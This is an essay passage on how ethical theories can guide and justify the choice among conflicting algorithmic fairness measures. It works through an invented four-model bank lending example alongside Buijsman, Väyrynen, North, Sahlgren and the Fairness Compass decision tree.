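# Guiding Action and Giving Reasons: What a Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Must Do to Justify a Trade-off

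## The choice between fairness measures, and what a theory is asked to supply

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether algorithms treat people fairly when they help decide who gets a loan, a job, a university place or release on bail. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistics for comparing how an algorithm treats different groups. These statistics conflict, and a model that does well on one often makes more mistakes overall, so somebody has to choose a trade-off. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman (2023) argued that an ethical theory for this choice must both settle which option to take and explain why it is best.

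A bank might use a model to approve or refuse loan applications based on what it knows about each applicant, such as income, debts and credit history. The decision comes before anyone can tell whether the applicant will repay. An approved applicant who repays is a true positive, and an approved applicant who defaults is a false positive. A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative, and a refused applicant who would have defaulted is a true negative. "Positive" here means approval, the answer the applicant wants. Work on credit often treats default as the positive outcome instead. In the chapter *Classification* of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

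The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of would-be repayers whom the model approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. Accuracy is the share of all applicants whom the model gets right, counting approved repayers and refused defaulters. A fairness measure compares figures of this kind across groups:

- Demographic parity holds when the model approves the same share of each group.
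- Equal true positive rates hold when people who would repay get a loan equally often in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named this "equal opportunity".
- Equal false positive rates hold when people who would default get a loan equally often in each group. Another name for this is predictive equality.
- Equalized odds, also a term from Hardt and his co-authors, means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates together.
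- Predictive parity holds when the same share of approved applicants repays in each group.

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a tool that many American states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so the tool satisfied predictive parity but not equal error rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the principle of treating like cases alike supports both sides, so it does not settle the dispute. In lending, two people may be alike because both would repay, which favours equal true positive rates, or because the model gave both the same prediction, which favours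 predictive parity because that prediction should mean the same thing for each of them.

### Why the measures conflict

Let p be the share of a group that would repay, known as the group's base rate. Repayers with a loan make up p × TPR of the group, and defaulters with a loan make up (1 − p) × FPR. Together they are everyone the model approves:

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Now suppose that equalized odds holds between groups A and B, so that one TPR and one FPR apply to both. Subtracting B's approval rate from A's gives:

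difference in approval rates = (p of A − p of B) × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which is no better than choosing applicants at random. Barocas and colleagues prove a more general version that covers scores as well as yes-or-no decisions. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) also conclude that either the base rates are equal or the predictor is useless.

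Better prediction does not close the gap in approval rates. With base rates of 80% for A and 50% for B, a model with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% in both groups approves 76% of A and 55% of B, a gap of 21 points. A perfect model, with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero, approves 80% of A and 50% of B, a gap of 30 points. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that even a perfect predictor fails demographic parity when base rates differ.

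Predictive parity has a similar problem. Among approved applicants, the ratio of repayers to defaulters is p × TPR to (1 − p) × FPR. In the same example, there are 18 repayers for each defaulter in A and 4.5 in B, although the model approves repayers at the same rate in both groups, and likewise defaulters. In this case a perfect model would help, because it would approve no defaulters, but no bank has a perfect model.

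Some pairs of measures can both be satisfied if another measure is given up. According to the *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), equal true positive rates are compatible with predictive parity provided that false positive rates differ. In the example, B's false positive rate would have to fall to 5%, a quarter of A's, so the bank would need to spot defaulters far better in B than in A. Buijsman's illustration of the conflict is therefore slightly too strong. He writes that a bank cannot give men and women loans equally often and also see them default equally often while their incomes differ. A bank could do this by turning away good applicants in the richer group until the loan and default rates matched across the groups, but true positive rates would then be unequal, and few people would call the result fair.

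### Four models for one bank

In an invented example, a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In A, 800 of the applicants would repay, and in B, 500 would. These repayment figures are assumed, since a real bank does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank has four candidate models. All four make the same decisions in A, approving 720 of the 800 repayers and 40 of the 200 defaulters, and differ only in their decisions in B.

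| | Approved repayers | Approved defaulters | TPR | FPR | Approval rate | Share of approved who repay | Overall accuracy, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, every model | 720 | 40 | 90% | 20% | 76% | 94.7% | – |
| Group B, Model 1 | 300 | 50 | 60% | 10% | 35% | 85.7% | 81.5% |
| Group B, Model 2 | 380 | 100 | 76% | 20% | 48% | 79.2% | 83% |
| Group B, Model 3 | 450 | 225 | 90% | 45% | 67.5% | 66.7% | 80.25% |
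| Group B, Model 4 | 480 | 280 | 96% | 56% | 76% | 63.2% | 79% |

Model 2 gives B the same false positive rate as A, Model 3 the same true positive rate, and Model 4 the same approval rate. Model 1 equalizes none of these rates, though it comes closest to predictive parity. No model on the list satisfies equalized odds.

Each successive model in the table lowers the bank's cutoff for B. The step from Model 1 to Model 2 adds 80 repayers and 50 defaulters, so accuracy rises. The next step adds 70 repayers and 125 defaulters, and accuracy falls from there on.

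However, the most accurate model may not be the most profitable, because accuracy counts a lost customer and a bad loan as equally serious mistakes. If a default costs the bank more than 1.6 times what a repaid loan earns, Model 1 is the most profitable of the four. Hardt and colleagues assumed a ratio of about 4.6 in a study of American credit scores. So a bank with ordinary commercial motives may well start with Model 1.

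Real lenders face menus like this one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes how retraining a model from a different random starting point can noticeably change the gap in approval rates while leaving the model's performance about the same. In the United States, a firm can be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that serves its business equally well.

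### Accuracy and the Pareto frontier

Part of the choice requires only the ethical judgement that accuracy and fairness are both worth having. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) call a decision system Pareto optimal if no available alternative is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such systems. Suppose the bank cares about accuracy and about narrowing the gap in approval rates. Model 2 is then better than Model 1 on both counts (83% accuracy against 81.5%, and a gap of 28 points against 41), so the bank can drop Model 1. Models 2, 3 and 4 remain, and moving from one to the next narrows the gap but lowers accuracy.

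The frontier depends on which fairness measure is used. For the gap in true positive rates, it consists of Models 2 and 3, and Model 4 drops out. For predictive parity, it consists of Models 1 and 2, so Model 1, which looked plainly inferior earlier, is now on the frontier. For the gap in false positive rates, Model 2 is the most accurate and also has no gap, so it is the only model on the frontier and there is nothing to trade off. Model 2's presence on every frontier is no argument for choosing it, because the most accurate model always lies on a frontier that has accuracy as one of its objectives.

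The size of the trade-off varies greatly between fairness measures. Hardt and colleagues compared the profitability of several measures using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. Their baseline was a lender that sets the most profitable cut-off for each racial group. A single cut-off for everybody kept 99.3% of this maximum profit, equal true positive rates kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures are illustrative because the study counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan, to show the differences between the measures more clearly.

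A drawback of equalized odds is that the lender has to predict as poorly for every group as it does for the group whose repayment is hardest to predict. The bank in the example could achieve equalized odds by giving A the error rates that B has under Model 2. It would then turn away 112 more people in A who would have repaid, and nobody in B would benefit.

There are also domains with no visible trade-off. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied American property taxes, where assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much. They simulated assessment models using 26 million sales and added more information about each property. Accuracy usually improved, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence against assuming a trade-off before looking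 for one. It only partly applies to lending, because a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair on the measures Smith and colleagues used, while a perfectly accurate lending model still approves 80% of A and 50% of B.

Improvements that require no trade-off also run out. Hays and colleagues retrained models on credit and housing data and found that, after about 60 models, each additional one narrowed the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. A bank that has trained that many models can gain little from training more, and it still has to choose between the ones it has.

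A place on the frontier does not make a model morally acceptable either. Wilms and Heitz show that for some fairness scores the frontier includes rules that approve the people in a group who are less likely to succeed and refuse those who are more likely to. Their framework handles one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds, and they describe the choice between conflicting criteria as both a philosophical and a mathematical problem. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) compared five types of model on American mortgage data from 2021, using a method that plots the trade-offs for the lender. They come to much the same view, acknowledging that the final choice relies heavily on the decision-maker's values.

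### What Buijsman asks of a theory

Buijsman thinks it immensely useful to calculate the frontier, since the bank can then see its options. But he objects that the bank still lacks help where it matters, in choosing a fairness measure and deciding where on the frontier to stop. For those decisions he wants a substantive theory, meaning an account of what fairness or justice consists in, and so of which outcomes or rules are fair and why. He looks for one in the work of John Rawls, though his demand for such a theory does not depend on choosing Rawls.

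The theory has to be action-guiding, meaning that an agent can use it to work out what to do, not only to judge actions afterwards. The bank needs a clear answer from it about which fairness measure to prioritise and how much accuracy to give up for that measure. Buijsman allows that there may be no single best option. In that case the theory should return several that are equally good "in a substantive sense", so that the bank has no fairness-based reason to prefer one over another.

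Substantive equality is a much stronger condition than being on the same Pareto frontier. Models 2 and 4 are both on the frontier for approval rates, so neither dominates the other. But Model 4 gives loans to 100 more people in B who will repay, and to 180 more who will default and may end up worse off for having borrowed. Considerations of fairness and welfare therefore conflict here. They might balance exactly, but no one can justifiably say so without weighing them, which requires a view of what counts as a reason and how much it counts.

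Buijsman makes the same move from outcomes to reasons. A theory that can recognise a tie must already contain an account of what would break it, so it has to relate the choice to "normative considerations about fairness and justice", not just provide a way of picking one option out of many. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an option, as opposed to a cause of its being chosen. If the bank uses Model 1 because its software supplier delivered it, that explains the choice but doesn't justify it. A rule of always taking the most accurate model would select Model 2, but it wouldn't explain why that model is better unless somebody added why accuracy should outweigh the fact that repayers in B get loans less often than repayers in A.

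Buijsman warns that without normative reasons, one risks a trade-off that is hard to defend "and thus not accepted by society". The first half is almost true by definition, since to defend a choice is to give reasons for it. The "thus" is a claim about how people behave, and he cites no evidence for it. He also conflates acceptance, which is whether people in fact go along with a decision, with acceptability, which is whether they have good reason to. Under Model 1, for example, the bank refuses 200 people in B who would have repaid, 40% of all the repayers there, against 10% in A. If those applicants never see the figures, they may well go along with the refusal even though the bank has given them no reason for it.

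## What it means for a theory to guide action and give reasons

Buijsman wants one theory both to guide the bank and to give it reasons, but moral philosophers usually treat these as separate aims. Väyrynen's *Ethical Theories and Moral Guidance* calls them the practical aim and the explanatory aim. A theory meets the practical aim if it identifies features of right actions that a conscientious person can recognise in time to act on them. It meets the explanatory aim if it identifies the features that make those actions right, which may differ from the ones the person can recognise.

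Utilitarianism is the usual example. On one common version, an action is right if no available alternative would produce more happiness. That may correctly explain what makes an action right, but nobody can add up all the happiness an action will produce. Many utilitarians therefore present the principle as a standard of rightness, not a procedure for making decisions. The bank would face the same difficulty if the right model were the one that left applicants best off over their whole lives, because it has to choose a model long before it could know which one that is.

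According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), such a utilitarian can respond that the best procedure is whichever one brings people closest to meeting the standard, and that finding it is an empirical question. The bank might come close to meeting its standard by following a simple rule, such as never letting the false positive rate in B exceed the rate in A, since a default can hurt the borrower. The rule would guide the choice, while the effect on applicants' lives would explain why the choice was right.

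### When guidance is adequate

Philosophers disagree about whether a theory is at fault if nobody can use it. Väyrynen formulates a moderate view, the Guidance Constraint, on which an ethical theory is better the more adequate the moral guidance it provides, other things being roughly equal. Poor guidance then counts against a theory without refuting it. He asks what would explain the constraint if theories are subject to it, but does not try to prove that they are.

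In Väyrynen's account, a theory gives adequate guidance if it makes available a reliable strategy for "doing the right thing for the right reasons". A reliable strategy can be a rule of thumb, as long as it works in the situations a person is likely to meet. The clause about reasons rules out people who do the right thing only to avoid punishment. A bank that chose Model 3 purely for fear of a lawsuit might be choosing correctly, but no ethical theory would be guiding it. A strategy is available if normal adults can follow it with their existing mental abilities, though Väyrynen lets us assume that they are trying to overcome tiredness and prejudice.

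A theory can also meet the constraint indirectly. Utilitarians since Mill have recommended ordinary moral rules, such as keeping promises, arguing that people who follow them produce more happiness than people who try to calculate which act would produce the most. Väyrynen accepts such rules as substitutes if people follow them in a way that is sensitive to how reliable the rules are.

He explains why guidance matters by appealing to autonomy and fairness. Someone who accepts a theory wants to live by it. If it gives them no reliable way to do so, they have to fall back on whims, tradition or coin tosses, and they no longer govern themselves by their own moral ideals. Fairness requires that nearly everyone be able to use the guidance. A theory may excuse ordinary people for failing to do what they could not have worked out, but a life full of excused wrongdoing is not much of a moral success,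 and it would be unfair to put a morally better life out of their reach.

A more familiar explanation is that "ought" implies "can". Väyrynen tests it on a case in which the only way to stop a bomb from killing millions is to open a safe and press a button inside. A bystander who does not know the combination is still physically able to dial it, as they could any other. So if "can" means physical ability, they ought to open the safe even though they have no idea how. The principle does better if "can" also includes being able to know how. But then we have to decide how much a person must be able to know. Väyrynen argues that this is already a moral question, so the principle cannot be a neutral conceptual truth, as its appeal required.

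Autonomy and fairness are moral values too, as Väyrynen admits, so failing to guide action is not a defect by the standards of a theory that gives them no weight. His explanation also suits a person better than a bank. It is odd to speak of a bank's autonomy, and a bank can hire statisticians, so it isn't limited to what a normal adult can work out. Guidance more plausibly matters in lending because applicants are the ones harmed when a bank cannot work out what its principles require.

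Väyrynen adds that a theory can guide people who cannot state its reasons, because we know more than we can articulate. An experienced loan officer might respond to all the right considerations without being able to list them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers hold a similar view, that an action can have moral worth even if the agent never spells out what justifies it. Responding to the right considerations may be enough for guidance, but the officer could not explain the decision to a refused applicant who asked. A theory can therefore guide action without providing public justification, which requires reasons that people with different reasonable moral views can all accept.

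### What a usable principle needs

North (2016), in *Principles as Guides*, gives a more detailed test, designed for theories of justice. Rawls described how an account of a just society gives citizens a long-term goal and helps them see which injustices are most urgent. North thinks this neglects a citizen who wants to know what to do now. His example is Amy, who is voting in a referendum on whether political parties should be funded by public money or by unlimited private donations. Suppose that justice requires equal basic liberties, including a fair chance to influence politics, and that unlimited donations would undermine this. Amy can then use the principle as a decision procedure to work out that she should vote for public funding.

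For a principle to work in this way, North requires four things of its verdicts:

- They are coherent. Critics of act utilitarianism argue that it fails here, because it makes no sense to rank the consequences of actions that nobody has yet performed.
- They are consistent, both across like cases and with the theory's other principles. A bank that required equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates would find the first pointing to Model 3 and the second to Model 2, so it would need a rule of priority.
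- They are determinate, meaning clear and definite about each option. "Treat all applicants with equal respect" fails this test, since a defender of any of the four models could claim to satisfy it.
- They cover a range of cases. "Choose Model 2" is perfectly determinate but useless for the next list of models.

The agent must also meet certain conditions. Amy must know that the principle applies to her, understand it, have the facts she needs to apply it, be right about those facts, and be able to do what it requires. North does not excuse avoidable ignorance. If Amy has never bothered to read the parties' policies, the principle still counts as action-guiding, and she is to blame for being unable to use it. But there are limits to what she has to learn. She need not give up her career and go into politics just because she could.

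The bank's difficulty is mostly factual. Suppose it has been using Model 1. It knows that 300 of the 350 people it approved in B repaid, but not how many of the 650 it refused would have repaid. The model's true positive rate in B is 75% if 100 of them would have repaid, and 50% if 300 would have. The example's figure of 60% assumes that 200 would have. So equal true positive rates can be a determinate principle even if the bank cannot apply it with confidence. By North's test, it matters what the bank could reasonably be expected to find out, for instance by lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse.

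### Guidance in an unjust world

Some political theorists, known as realists, argue that theories of justice like Rawls's are no use in practice because they assume that everybody complies with the principles of justice, and many people don't. North replies that other people's refusal to comply cannot make a principle less determinate, and seldom stops anyone from working out what the principle requires. At most, their refusal affects whether those who are willing to comply still can, or still must.

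He illustrates this with a principle under which citizens pay tax so that nobody has less than enough. If some evade the tax, the others may have to pay more to cover the shortfall, or they may owe only their original share, which leaves some people with less than enough. Either way, the principle still guides everyone. Sometimes, however, one person's refusal removes another's duty. If a lifeboat needs a crew of six and two of the six lifeguards refuse to go, the other four cannot launch it, so they have no duty to. The principle then guides only the two who refused, since they could still do their part.

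North concedes that duties often lapse like this in radically unjust societies, but argues that they usually don't in moderately just ones. His reason is that when a duty lapses, nobody does what justice requires, whereas the institutions of a moderately just society are at least partly just. But a society could be partly just because people fulfil some duties, even if other duties lapse completely. Still, he seems right about many everyday cases, probably including lending. If every competitor used the equivalent of Model 1, the bank could still adopt Model 3. It might lose some profit, but only a ruinous loss would plausibly cancel the duty.

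Non-compliance is part of a wider problem with ideal theory, which derives principles by assuming that the world is simpler and better than it is. Valentini, in *On the Apparent Paradox of Ideal Theory*, presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: any sound theory of justice is action-guiding, any sound theory of justice is ideal, and no ideal theory is action-guiding. Valentini rejects the third claim, while G. A. Cohen rejects the first because he thinks political philosophy is about what we should think, even when those thoughts make no practical difference.

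She does not count it against a theory that people lack the motivation to follow it, because one purpose of a theory of justice is to criticise such people. She also accepts that a theory may leave day-to-day decisions open until someone has looked at the facts and exercised judgement. In this respect she asks for less than Buijsman, and less than North, who wants direct guidance about what to do here and now. She does take seriously the objection that principles designed for an ideal world are irrelevant or even harmful in ours.

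Valentini thinks this is true of some ideal theories, those that idealise the thing they apply to. When Rawls derives his principles for a single society, he assumes there is no sexism. But the principles apply to the institutions that societies actually have, including the family, so they can condemn arrangements under which women lose out by raising children. His theory of international justice, by contrast, assumes that liberal states already deal fairly with other countries. Following the philosopher Thomas Pogge, Valentini points out that actual liberal states support rules under which anyone who controls a country's territory may borrow in its name and use its resources, which gives corrupt elites an incentive to seize power. A theory on which these states merely owe assistance to poor countries leaves out their part in keeping those countries poor.

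The same distinction applies to lending. A theory might safely assume that banks will comply with its principles. Assuming that the gap between A's repayment rate of 80% and B's of 50% arose fairly would be riskier, because the theory may have to judge the history behind that gap. Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, finds that much research on fair machine learning relies on ideal theory, treating a fairness measure as the ideal and any disparity as distance from it. Critics object that this approach does little about existing injustice. Sahlgren considers ideal and nonideal approaches complementary because they address different questions.

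### What to do with a theory nobody can use

A theory might be correct about justice and still be too hard to apply. Holly Smith, a moral philosopher, examines three responses to this problem in her book *Making Morality Work*. The austere response is to leave the theory unchanged, on the view that the defect lies in the people using it. The pragmatic response is to treat usability as a test of whether the theory is correct, and to revise it until people can use it. The hybrid response is to keep the theory as the account of right and wrong but add decision guides, simpler rules for people who cannot apply the theory directly.

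In a review of *Making Morality Work*, Graham (2019) explains that Smith prefers the austere response when people are mistaken about the facts and the hybrid response when they are uncertain. Someone with false beliefs can still derive an instruction from the theory and act on it, even if it is the wrong one, whereas someone who is uncertain may be unable to derive any instruction.

*Moral Decision Guides* (Smith 2022) discusses a well-known case of choice under uncertainty. A doctor is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug B will certainly bring a partial cure, which Smith values at 40. One of drugs A and C will cure the patient completely, with a value of 50, and the other will kill him, with a value of −100. The doctor thinks A and C are equally likely to be the cure, so each has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. In fact A is the cure, so A is objectively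 right. Yet virtually everyone agrees that a conscientious doctor would choose B, and a decision guide such as "maximise expected value" supports this choice.

An agent who follows a decision guide is applying a theory only if she uses the guide because she believes it suits that theory. Two banks might both insist on equal false positive rates, one because it believes this protects the most vulnerable borrowers and the other to please a regulator. Only the first bank is applying a view about justice.

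People can also be unsure which decision guide to use. Smith therefore adds rules for ranking the guides, then rules for ranking those rules, and so on without end. Graham doubts that this helps, because he expects people to become more uncertain as the questions become more abstract. He favours the austere response throughout and thinks that theories are easier to use under uncertainty than Smith allows. If a button has a 50% chance of producing more happiness and otherwise does nothing, a utilitarian knows enough to press it. But that case is easy because pressing the button cannot make things worse. The doctor's choice is harder because she knows that the only safe drug is not the best one. Choosing a lending model is more like the doctor's case, since moving from Model 2 to Model 3 could help or harm people in B overall, depending on how badly a default hurts them.

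Smith concedes that a few people may be uncertain at every level. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, argues that the problem is far more general, and that no theory can settle what to do even for someone who knows all the moral facts. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. There could be a rival concept, similar to "ought", by which we should not. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which concept to act on. Asking which one they *ought* to act on would not help, because the answer under each concept is to act on that concept. Even without a rival concept, they could wonder whether to do what they ought to do. Clarke-Doane concludes that deliberation ends in an intention, which no belief can replace.

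If he is right, this applies equally to every theory, so it is no reason to prefer one to another. He also accepts that people can simply decide to use a theory, so a theory can still be usable in a more modest sense. A bank that has decided to be fair can still ask which model fairness requires, and Buijsman wants a theory to answer that question.

### Fairness criteria as guides

In another 2024 article, Sahlgren applies conditions like North's to the frameworks that developers use to make their models fair. In his example, Emily is building a model to predict which applicants will do well at a college. She consults a framework that contains fairness criteria and a technique for adjusting the model to meet them.

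The framework should explain what makes a model fair and treat similar models alike. It should determine whether each model is permissible, have a clear scope, and require nothing that conflicts with the facts. Emily has to know when the framework applies, understand it, have accurate information, and be able to comply.

Existing frameworks often give too little guidance. A popular criterion requires similar predictions for similar people, but Emily has to decide what makes two applicants similar. Other criteria measure the gap between groups but don't specify how large a gap is acceptable, which a numerical threshold could fix. A framework needs a way to resolve conflicts between criteria, such as an order of priority or a requirement to consult the people affected. Emily may also lack the data she needs, because privacy rules can prevent her from seeing applicants' race or gender, and nobody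 can observe how rejected applicants would have done.

Sahlgren also distinguishes direct from indirect guidance. Direct guidance settles which of the available options are permissible. For example, a doctor whose principles rank a patient's autonomy above the duty to save the patient's life knows not to operate if the patient refuses surgery. Indirect guidance offers an ideal to work towards, much as a theory of justice does for citizens in Rawls's account. Suppose Emily's framework requires both equalized odds and predictive parity, but no available model satisfies both. Sahlgren thinks the two criteria can still guide her indirectly by showing her which disparities to reduce over time.

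This example needs a correction because Sahlgren defines predictive parity, both here and in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, as equal true positive rates. Equalized odds includes equal true positive rates, so on his definition any model that satisfied equalized odds would also satisfy predictive parity, and the two would not conflict. The conflict does arise on the standard definition, which in lending requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. As groups A and B showed, those shares can differ even when equalized odds holds.

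With the standard definition, indirect guidance is less helpful than Sahlgren suggests. If the bank moves from Model 1 to Model 2, it gets closer to equalized odds, because the gap in true positive rates falls from 30 points to 14 and the gap in false positive rates falls from 10 points to zero. But it gets further from predictive parity, because the gap in the share of approved applicants who repay grows from 9 points to 15.5. The bank cannot tell whether the move is progress unless it has a reason to care more about one criterion than the other.

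### One demand or two

North seems to think that a theory must give correct reasons to guide action. He writes that a theory of justice is action-guiding only if its principles correctly explain what makes institutions just, since otherwise they would lead people away from justice. But he also grants that a principle can be action-guiding and wrong about justice, and he leaves correctness out of his final summary of the criteria. These remarks are compatible only if he sometimes uses "action-guiding" to mean giving the right directions and sometimes to mean just giving directions that people can use.

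Sahlgren's account has a similar ambiguity. Explanation is one of his conditions for guidance, yet he agrees that principles can guide without being right, and he sets aside whether a model that satisfies a framework is really fair. In effect, his condition requires a framework to specify which properties it counts as fair, but not to give any reason for caring about them.

Buijsman separates the two demands more clearly. He describes a published decision tree for choosing a fairness measure as "clearly action-guiding", because anyone who answers its questions ends up with a single measure. He then objects that the tree does not supply the reasons users need for their answers.

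The bank's options support his view. The rule of always choosing the most accurate model meets North's conditions on verdicts, because the bank could apply it to any list of models, but it gives no reason to put accuracy first. The view that lending is fair when it leaves applicants best off over their lives gives a reason, but the bank cannot use it to choose a model. The two demands are therefore distinct, since a theory can meet either without meeting the other.

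Väyrynen's definition connects guiding action with giving reasons, because adequate guidance leads people to act for the right reasons. But he takes the right reasons to be whichever ones the theory identifies, so a false theory could meet the definition. Buijsman's proposal has a related gap. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) objects that he merely appeals to the influence of Rawls's conception of justice and does not defend his choice of it. A theory can give a reason for every verdict without giving the bank a good reason to adopt the theory.

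In practice, though, guidance often depends on reasons, because simple rules can go wrong. Buijsman imagines a bank that wants to widen access to credit and follows the decision tree to demographic parity, but may then harm the people it meant to help by giving them loans they cannot repay. If the bank adopted Model 4 and knew only the rule, it would see equal approval rates and conclude that nothing was wrong. A bank that knew the rule was there to benefit people in B would have a reason to check what happened to the 280 borrowers there who default, and to change the rule if the harm outweighed the benefit.

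## The view that a formal selection procedure is enough

A bank could reply to Buijsman that it needs a sound procedure, not a theory of justice. It can choose a fairness measure by answering the questions in a decision tree, then use a weighting rule to select one model from the Pareto frontier. The answer is definite, and anyone can check the steps. The worry is that these are bare selection procedures, which pick one option without any account of what makes it better.

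### From questions to a fairness measure

The decision tree that Buijsman discusses is the Fairness Compass, from *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021). Ruf and Detyniecki designed it to help developers choose among ten fairness measures.

The tree's first question is whether any policy, whether from the law, a regulator or the bank's own guidelines, requires the bank to boost a disadvantaged group. If one does, the bank must choose between equal numbers from each group and numbers in proportion to the group's size. For example, if ten women and two men apply for a job, an employer who wants equal numbers interviews two of each, while one who wants proportional numbers interviews five women and one man. A bank has no target number of loans for each group, so it would probably choose proportional numbers. That choice leads to demographic parity, which only Model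 4 satisfies.

A bank without such a policy follows a longer branch. Buijsman sketches a set of answers that leads to equal false positive rates, which only Model 2 satisfies. Filled out for the bank, they are:

1. Should the measure reflect the difference in base rates? Yes, because the bank accepts that 80% of A and 50% of B would repay.
2. Is there a reliable record of the true outcomes, or "ground truth"? Yes, because the bank eventually learns who repays.
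3. Does fairness depend more on precision (the share of approved applicants who repay) or on recall (the true positive rate)? On recall.
4. Does the model produce a score or a yes-or-no decision? A decision.
5. Which mistakes matter most for fairness? False positives, because a default can hurt the borrower.

The bank could easily have answered several of these questions differently. Ruf and Detyniecki allow a developer to treat base rates as equal if the recorded difference stems from historical discrimination. A bank that explains B's lower repayment rate by such discrimination ends up at demographic parity after all. The question about ground truth might lead a cautious bank to the same result, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the bank regards lending as a high-risk use, in which both kinds of mistake matter, the tree leads to equalized odds, which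 none of the four models satisfies.

The question about recall has a different problem, which is that the tree can lead a bank to a model that conflicts with the bank's reason for its answer. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest that a lender might focus on recall so that creditworthy applicants get loans at an equally high rate in every group. That is a reason for equal true positive rates, and so for Model 3. But the tree uses the answer only to rule out measures such as predictive parity. A bank can answer "recall" for this reason, then answer that false positives matter most, and end up with Model 2, which approves 76% of the repayers in B and 90% in A.

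The tree also leaves open how much accuracy the bank should give up for the measure it selects.

### From a frontier to a model

Suppose the bank adopts demographic parity as its measure but is willing to fall short of it for the sake of accuracy. It can give each model a score for accuracy and a score for parity, and then add them up using weights. Accuracy varies by only 4 points across the four models, while the gap in approval rates varies by 41, so the bank first rescales both to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

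accuracy score = (accuracy − 79) / 4

parity score = (41 − approval gap) / 41

| | Accuracy score | Parity score | Total with equal weights | Total with 0.4 on accuracy, 0.6 on parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0.317 | 0.659 | 0.590 |
| Model 3 | 0.313 | 0.793 | 0.553 | 0.601 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

Equal weights select Model 2. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the latter on parity, select Model 3, which beats Model 4 by less than 0.001. Model 3 wins only if the weight on parity is between about 0.591 and 0.601. Model 2 wins below that range and Model 4 wins above it.

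The method doesn't determine which weights are right. Even equal weights imply a particular trade-off, since after the rescaling they treat 4 points of accuracy as worth 41 points of the approval gap. Suppose the bank first removes Model 1, which is less accurate than Model 2 and also has a larger gap. The largest remaining gap is 28 points, so equal weights now treat 4 points of accuracy as worth only 28 points of the gap. Model 3 then scores highest, with 0.504 against 0.500 for each of the others. The choice among the other models therefore depends on whether Model 1 is included, even though the bank has no reason to adopt Model 1 on these criteria. Without any rescaling, equal weights would select Model 4.

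Other rules have the same difficulty. The rule "Take the most accurate model with a gap of at most 10 points" selects Model 3, and the same rule with a limit of 30 points selects Model 2, but someone has to set the limit.

In some research on frontiers, the weights have a clearer meaning. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, consider a lender that has to use a single model for two groups. The lender minimises

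λ × (error in the first group) + (1 − λ) × (error in the second group)

and, in the cases they concentrate on, moving λ from 0 to 1 traces out the whole frontier. If the first group makes up 90% of the population, a λ of 0.9 gives every person equal weight, while a λ of 0.5 gives the two groups equal weight. Fallah and colleagues can see a case for either. They treat λ as a judgement about how much an error in each group costs society, and leave that judgement to whoever sets the policy.

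Even a well-chosen λ may not produce the intended trade-off, because a lender has repayment records for a limited number of borrowers and can only estimate the model it wants. Fallah and colleagues show that the resulting inaccuracy can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, as if the lender had used different weights. More careful data collection can help. If the characteristics that predict default differ greatly between the groups, and the lender can't learn about its applicants from other sources, it should gather repayment records on similar numbers of borrowers from each group.

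Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, calculate the frontier first and then let the stakeholders choose a point on it, once they can see what each policy would sacrifice. They measure the benefits and harms of decisions, whereas most work on frontiers measures the accuracy of predictions. In an example using German credit data, they allowed the lender to set a separate cut-off for each group. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility when fairness meant making the worse-off group as well off as possible, but less than 75% when it meant leaving no gap in welfare between the groups. A bank can use these figures to see how much depends on its idea of fairness, but not to decide which idea to adopt, and Gupta and colleagues state that they do not aim to prescribe a single best policy.

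### The case for procedures

Formal procedures still have advantages. Once the bank has fixed its answers and weights, it gets a definite result, and outsiders can inspect how it got there. Anyone can work out from the table above that Model 3 wins only within a tiny range of weights, which is more exact than anything they could work out about a loan committee's sense of fairness.

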